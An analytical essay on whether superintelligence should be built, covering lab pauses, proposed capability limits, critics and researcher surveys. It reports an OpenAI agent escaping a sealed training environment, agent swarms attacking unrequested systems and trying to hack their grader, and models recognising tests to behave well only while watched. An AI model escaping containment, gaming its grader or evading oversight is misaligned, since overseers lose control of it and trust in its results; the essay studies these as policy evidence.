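These facts show that Anthropic sped up AI development, but not by how much. Its rivals would have continued without it, perhaps some months behind and perhaps with weaker safeguards. Staying in the race is justified if the safety a careful company adds outweighs the research time it takes from everyone else, but nobody has measured either. Amodei's evidence for the added safety is mostly his own account of how competitors respond.

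Events in late 2026 weaken one premise of the case for staying in the race, that a leading company can't slow down alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sealed-off training environment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a short delay, though, and both companies remain in the race. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that some people who build AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

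### What "safe" would have to mean

"Not until it is safe" is a useful condition only if people can tell when a system is safe. Altman and Brockman think alignment alone would not be enough. In a passage Faisal quotes, they write that even if a system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They think people must also be able to monitor and steer it. A test of safety also has to specify how much risk is tolerable. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. One chance in a thousand and one in a million are both very small, but waiting for the second could take far longer.

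It is also unclear when researchers could collect the evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have the system to study. Forbidding all progress until safety is proven might therefore prevent the research needed to prove it. Allowing progress one step at a time would avoid this problem, but the fatal step might look much like the harmless ones before it.

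Amodei called for a slowdown in September because of two developments. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

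He does not want companies to judge their own safety alone, so his plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, as supervisors have in some banks. Anthropic has given such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the result shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about the race. Still, without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

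Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He argues that Amodei should not set the pace even if his concern is genuine, and in September Amodei's company was both ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Even if experts agreed that advanced AI was safe, that would not mean the public had consented to it. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would give it time to deliberate. The 2025 statement goes further and calls for strong public support. One person who replied to Tegmark rejected this demand, but not the one for scientific consensus, arguing that elected representatives generally make better decisions than polls or referendums. Either method, if used in only one country, would leave people elsewhere without a say.

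### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. They asked every leading AI company to make the same commitment, but they did not call for a halt and described it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

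One proposal would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. The same rules would apply to every company so that cautious ones did not fall behind.

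As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they give governments no role, whereas Amodei had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. Until someone settles these details, a company can make the commitment without changing what it does.

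For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = *e*^loss.

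A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, which OpenAI calls "our closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

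Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan then gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

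The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

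Kaplan's second reason is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

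The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but they make the first objection hard to answer if loss is the only measure. Pachocki, however, suggested limits based on both loss and other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

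Those measures are closer to what people fear but harder to obtain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. When METR's evaluators examined the same question from inside Anthropic, both they and the company's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant.

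## The view that it should not be built, or is the wrong goal

Some people would oppose superintelligence even if companies learned to measure and monitor it well. The protest group Stop AI thinks nobody will ever be able to control it. Others fear what people would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them, or wonder what it would leave for people to do. Some critics think superintelligence is the wrong goal for research and the wrong subject for public debate.

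If engineers proved that a superintelligence would always do what its operators intended, that would answer Stop AI's main objection. It would do little to answer the other objections, and some people would worry more, because reliable obedience also makes a powerful machine easier to misuse.

### Nobody could control it

In its written proposal, Stop AI argues that no experiment can show that a superintelligence will never want something that leads to human extinction. The group knows that others hope a superintelligence will cure cancer, but thinks it makes no sense to build one for such benefits without proof that it will "stay safe forever". It therefore concludes that nobody should ever build one.

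Years of operation without a disaster are weak evidence that an AI system's risk is very small. After *n* such years, observers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is under one in a million would take three million years. Small risks also add up, and at a constant one in a thousand per year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is 37 percent. A clever enough system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

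No experiment shows that a bridge will stand forever either, but engineers trust bridges because they understand what holds them up. Stop AI can fairly reply that a falling bridge does not end the species. The question is then whether anyone could understand a superintelligence well enough to trust it. The actor Stephen Fry says in Hardin's release that superintelligence would "by definition" be beyond human understanding and control. But the release defines it only by how well it performs cognitive tasks, so his conclusion needs an argument.

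Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* takes an example from a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under direct control stops immediately, in the middle of the motorway. A car that interprets the order sensibly pulls over at the first safe place, and one that guesses the passenger's purpose drives on to a rest stop with a toilet. A car that acts for the passenger's good without waiting for orders might stop at a gym. The passenger decides less as the car gets better at looking after them, and Yampolskiy thinks no arrangement offers both full safety and full control.

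In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a mathematical argument that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, it could also show whether any ordinary program ever finishes. Someone could build an AI that runs the ordinary program and harms people only if it finishes, and the checker's verdict on that AI would give the answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a program finishes, so the checker cannot exist.

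This rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can decline to run anything they have not verified. They have proved some compilers and operating-system kernels correct. Those programs are far smaller than a modern AI model and have exact specifications, while nobody has an exact specification of "harm". So control may be very hard to prove, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

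Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic people in the debate, call for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they do not want it to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They want humanity's descendants to be free to become whatever they wish. *Stop AI*, a Substack essay that happens to share the protest group's name, argues for an indefinite global pause because some plans for staying in control might work but nobody can count on them. That claim is much easier to defend than Yampolskiy's, and it is enough to justify stopping now, though not a ban that no later discovery could lift.

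The protest group Stop AI wants such a ban. It would create an American agency to enforce the ban and staff it only with people who believe that control is impossible, so if someone did prove otherwise, the officials responsible would be the people least likely to accept the proof. The group also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4. Because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, it would eventually phase out any neural network whose training took more than 10¹² arithmetic operations. A recent smartphone can do that many in about a second, so the limit would end almost all modern machine learning. The figure may be a mistake, since the proposal compares it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, which is measured in operations per second. But any permanent ban has to get stricter as algorithms improve. A commenter on the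 Substack essay *Stop AI* thought such a ban would require dismantling the whole supply chain for computing, and feared that society would lose the ability to make technological progress.

### Obedience would not make it safe

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would escape control and too little about the power it would confer. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for an airborne virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people who have no symptoms. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and killed dozens of people.

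A well-aligned model would refuse the request. But armies, open-source developers and people who object to any limit on the truth would use many of the same techniques to build models that did not refuse. Removing safeguards is also cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

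The example depends on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some possible technology would devastate civilisation once people discovered it. Nielsen considers an extreme version in which the technology is also cheap and easy to use, and calls it a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but his candidates include mirror bacteria, which are organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, and nuclear weapons simple enough to make at home. He thinks that people cannot gain deep knowledge of nature without also gaining dangerous uses for it. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to the atomic bomb. Superintelligence might find in a few years a recipe for ruin that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

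Advanced AI would also give far more people the means to destroy the world. Suppose that one person in 100 million would try to do so in any given year. If only 1,000 experts had the skill, one of them would try about once in 100,000 years. If a billion people could do it with AI's help, about ten of them would try every year.

Nielsen also argues that alignment work speeds up the race to build advanced AI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, which drew huge sums of money and many talented people into the race. Nielsen expects this to happen repeatedly, because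 alignment makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press. Companies will pay for that kind of safety anyway, but they have much less reason to pay for stronger institutions or defences against new weapons. He therefore thinks one more person almost always does more good working on those, or for a pause, than on alignment. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and very much hopes that he is wrong.

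The history of ChatGPT shows that alignment research can speed up the industry, but not by how much, because companies already had strong reasons to find some way of making their chatbots behave. In 2023, Christiano defended his work partly by arguing that researchers had to solve the easier problems before they could make progress on harder ones. Suppose that alignment work lowers the risk of losing control by ten percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by two years. If institutions could have cut the risk of misuse by two points in each of those years, the work still lowers the total risk by six points, but if they could have cut it by six points a year, the work raises the total risk by two. Nielsen gives no such estimates, so his argument is a good reason to count the harm from speeding up AI but does not establish that this harm exceeds the benefit of alignment work.

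The main reply to Nielsen's wider argument is that societies adapt. Anyone can start a fire for free, but cities survive because people have spent centuries developing building codes, alarms and fire brigades. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 Americans spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost $55 billion to it. Defenders could also use superintelligence to design vaccines and screen orders for dangerous DNA. Nielsen agrees that this approach will work well at first, but he fears that new dangers will later arrive faster than institutions can respond, and that defenders would lose if they failed in even one field. An acquaintance he greatly respects thinks a vulnerable world is extremely unlikely, and neither can prove the other wrong.

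His colleague Steve Byrnes raises another possibility, that one superintelligence will end up controlling everything, in which case its alignment matters most. Nielsen replies that he never said alignment did not matter, only that it is one part of safety and already gets plenty of effort. A single dominant system could stop cultists from making weapons, but whoever controlled it would have more power than any government in history.

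Proving that an AI obeys its operator does not help here, because the operator might be the cultist. Evidence that no recipe for ruin exists would help, as would institutions strong enough to contain one. Nielsen does not argue that superintelligence must never exist, and better government could reassure him where better engineering could not.

### People would lose what they value

Some people would not want superintelligence even if it were safe, everyone shared in the wealth and no cultist could get access to it. Stop AI warns about extinction, but it also writes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and that people who enjoyed their work will lose their purpose when machines take it. These are claims about what makes a life good, which safety tests don't address.

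Religious writers have developed the idea further. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's main document on AI, teaches that human dignity comes from God and does not depend on skill or achievement. On that view, a cleverer machine cannot take it away. But the document also treats work as part of the meaning of life and warns against letting technology increasingly replace it. It describes looking to AI as a substitute for God as a kind of idolatry, though it does not call for a ban. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Teachers and actors also have an interest in protecting their jobs, but they could still be right about the purpose of work.

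Amodei answers that most people are not the best at anything and still find their lives meaningful. This is a good answer, but a limited one. People still love chess even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but little else depends on who wins a game of chess. If a doctor knows that overruling the machine will usually hurt the patient, nobody needs that doctor's judgement any more, which is a greater loss than no longer being the best. The same could happen to voters and parents.

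Defenders of superintelligence can reply that an obedient machine would leave people whatever work and decisions they wanted to keep. But individuals might find these hard to keep. A hospital that insisted on human diagnosis would lose patients to one that did not, even if every doctor and many patients regretted the change. Laws could protect some human roles, but patients would get worse diagnoses. Bostrom's point about the harm of delay is harder to answer, because people who are ill now would also miss the cures superintelligence could bring, unless more limited AI could find them in time.

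In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence is worth having. Most discussion of AI safety assumes that it is and treats alignment as the remaining problem. Klotz tests that assumption against the history of life. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 1,500 times as long without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, the animals most likely to survive were small and would eat almost anything, and mammals' brains grew only afterwards. Humans have also invented several ways of wiping themselves out. Klotz thinks that this danger comes from general intelligence itself, because every great power to change the world can also do great harm, and that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit it.

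The comparison between horseshoe crabs and *Homo sapiens* is less damaging than it looks, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Primates as a group go back at least 55 million years. Klotz also considers general intelligence the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. But cyanobacteria, one of the paper's examples of lasting success, filled the air with oxygen that was toxic to much of the life around them, and may have set off a global ice age. Klotz accepts that the most compelling objection is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but replies that people seem to create comparable dangers faster than they learn to prevent them. Klotz also grants that understanding and beauty may be worth having even if they do not help a species last. Klotz does not call for a ban but asks those who want to build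 AGI to show that its risks are manageable.

Building advanced AI also raises a problem that would remain even if it were proven safe for humans. If an artificial mind were conscious, it might be able to suffer, and its makers would owe it something like what parents owe a child. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people have a duty not to build machines to which they would owe anything.

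### It is the wrong goal

Another group of critics thinks that talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, is the problem. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, objects that the debate treats a speculative technology as inevitable. It argues that people then ask how to align superintelligence and stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. The paper quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, so things can stay normal only if the trends behind this growth stop. Someone can accept this forecast and still want governments to intervene, and campaigners for a ban do not think superintelligence is inevitable.

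Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any injustice happening today. The 1 percent is a guess rather than an observed frequency, and such a calculation has no natural place for rights. They add that attention to distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it costs them nothing in the near term. They do take long-term risks seriously, and suggest that human rights violations could leave democracies too weak to deal with a real threat to humanity.

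Their criticism works against arguments that depend on the far future, but many people's arguments do not. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The probability is still a guess, but ignoring the risk amounts to guessing zero. The claim about companies is also less convincing now, since OpenAI's pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. The description of AGI as hypothetical is less convincing too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban, OpenAI released Astra, a model that Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

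In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that AGI is the wrong goal. They say engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, such as reading X-rays, because they know what counts as failure, but cannot do the same for a machine meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks. They also trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they say have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the result is systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while the companies talk about benefiting humanity. This history may help explain whom developers overlook, but the origin of a goal does not show whether reaching it would be good, and many people want AGI for reasons unrelated to these movements.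 The argument about testing is harder to answer, because although companies do test general systems, their tests cover a small part of what the systems can do.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. New methods have to become useful products, and organisations then have to rebuild their work around them. Factories took decades to do this with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that humans dominate the planet because they use tools, and that AI is another tool. They think people can control it through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, without perfecting its goals. They would rather make society more resilient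 than restrict who may build advanced AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

The main reply is that AI, unlike electric motors, can help design better versions of itself. By September 2026, according to Amodei, AI was doing much of the work of building its successors. That speeds up invention more than adoption, so the forecast of slow change across the economy could still prove right. The escape of OpenAI's agent is more direct evidence against the claim about control, because a sealed-off environment is the sort of ordinary safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could answer that the company noticed the failure and stopped to deal with it, as a normal industry should.

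A proof that superintelligence was safe would not satisfy these critics. An obedient machine can still deny someone a benefit because of biased data, if its owner set it up that way. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model could be safe in itself, because harm depends on how and where people use it. Nielsen agrees, and says that nobody achieves fire safety by making safe matches. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary institutions to keep up with the technology, while Nielsen fears that they won't.

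## What AI researchers say in surveys

Bengio, Sutton and Narayanan are computer scientists who want very different futures. Two teams have surveyed thousands of less famous researchers to find out which views are common. They are AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI, and the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL).

In the AI Impacts survey, more than half of researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the UCL survey, about 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These are the surveys' best-known findings, and both could be true of the same people even though they seem to conflict, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

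### How good or bad researchers expect advanced AI to be

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper two years after the survey, but the answers date from less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

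The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes. The best, "extremely good", could mean that people soon flourish far more than they do now, and the worst, "extremely bad", could mean human extinction. Between these were "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad".

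Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, and 59 percent of pessimists put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5 percent or more. Across all respondents, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

A respondent can be an optimist in this sense and still be seriously worried, because the label depends only on whether good or bad outcomes get more of the probability. Suppose a researcher gives 35 percent to extremely good, 30 to on balance good, 15 to neutral, 10 to on balance bad and 10 to extremely bad. She counts as an optimist because she gives 65 percent to good outcomes and 20 to bad ones, although she sees a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction. Her answer doesn't show whether she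 wants anyone to build HLMI, since people disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", partly to see how much the wording mattered:

| What respondents judged | Number who answered | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 38% |
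| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment at any time | 1,321 | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet more respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Different people answered each question and the gap is small enough to be due to chance, but naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. It is safer to read these percentages as rough expressions of worry than as calculated risks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which reports on an earlier survey that also produced a figure of 5 percent, says the figure "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities".

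Respondents also worried about risks other than extinction. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Seventy-three percent did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and the same share did for dangerous groups using it to make things like engineered viruses. Fifty-five percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which suggests that many of those who thought the public misunderstood the research still considered the risks real.

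AI researchers were most evenly divided over speed. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. Only 5 percent chose much slower progress, while 16 percent chose much faster. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes one of the most common objections to slowing down, the fear of falling behind a rival. Most respondents still did not choose slower progress. However, the options did not include stopping, and "somewhat slower" could mean a delay of months or years.

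Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022, while their median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Both were unchanged in 2023. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The results were not among the latest posts on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026.

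### Who wants AI to go faster

The UCL team wanted to know whether ordinary researchers share the priorities of the technology leaders and prominent scientists who dominate public debate. In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work before journals publish it. The team analysed 4,260 replies from people in 92 countries, more than three-quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations. The first results came out in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and a fuller account followed from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

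Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 percent of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two roughly equal and 9 percent saw more risks. A far larger share of the British public saw more risks than benefits. About 40 percent of the researchers nevertheless disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and 29 percent agreed. The statement is extreme, so even someone happy with the current speed could disagree with it.

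The team also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining AGI or giving a date. Fifty-one percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Five percent of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

The group keener on speed is also more afraid of catastrophe. Both attitudes depend on taking very powerful AI seriously, and a researcher who expects only better chatbots has less reason to hurry or to be afraid. The survey can't show whether people favour speed because resistance seems pointless, which is how Tegmark described the camp that would race, or whether people who want AGI persuade themselves that it is coming anyway.

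O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people a step further away. If so, executives and investors might see less of AI's everyday failures than researchers do, and therefore sound surer that it will save or destroy the world.

This survey is a weak test of that idea. It did not cover executives and investors as a group, and it reported no comparison between respondents who work mostly on AI and those who work on it only sometimes. It did compare researchers with the public, but on a question about training data, only 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the public. The survey is better evidence that researchers disagree with one another far more than the most outspoken people suggest.

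### Where the 3 percent comes from

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came to 3.4 percent, which they round down to 3.

The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. The share for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories, because it counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to 12 percent, or somewhat less if any answers fell into more than one category. Grouping other categories raises their totals too, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned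 malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use of AI.

The paper's abstract correctly states that only 3 percent of researchers "prioritise existential risks". Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show that researchers are unconcerned, because each respondent was asked for only one worry and most people have several. Few homeowners might name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most would still want insurance against it.

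The 3 percent figure is therefore good evidence that AI researchers in general are not preoccupied with extinction. It does not measure how likely they think extinction is, so it does not conflict with the AI Impacts results. As Tech Brew points out, the figure dates from the summer of 2024, before models that reason step by step arrived.

### Forecasts from 2026

Newer figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, so they are not a sample of AI researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and members of the public.

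In April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters surveyed expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About 73 percent of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

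A month later the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10 percent of the people alive to die within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates for two possible worlds. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert estimates:

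| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If companies soon build what they say they want to build, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in ten. These estimates are not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey, because they include disasters that most people would survive, and they exclude a peaceful but permanent loss of human control.

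Combining the two rows into a single estimate requires knowing how likely rapid progress is, which the panel's earlier answers do not show. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled each scenario, but reported the answers as if they were probabilities. A panellist who was sure that progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, and the institute corrected its wording.

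There is some reason to take the rapid scenario seriously. In the spring wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress the experts had expected over eight months had happened within three weeks of the survey's opening.

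### Funding, framing and silence

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Some researchers suspect that funders with ties to effective altruism influenced the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace replies that her group's beliefs are more varied than people think, and that she has written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction.

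Nobody has shown that the money changed the results. The UCL team, which had public funding, also has a point of view, since it presents its 3 percent figure as a "corrective" to the AI safety community's focus on speculative risks. Surveys by other teams also find that serious worry is common but not universal. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36 percent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

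The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the AI Impacts questions. He told Scientific American that many of them reflected a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace answered that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

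Researchers' answers can depend heavily on how a question is asked. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. They suspect that researchers, who are used to numbers, would be less easily swayed. The medians for their own extinction questions stayed between 5 and 10 percent, but those questions were similar to one another.

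O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. That criticism doesn't fit the outcome question, which let respondents divide their probability among five outcomes, and 64 percent gave some chance to both extremes.

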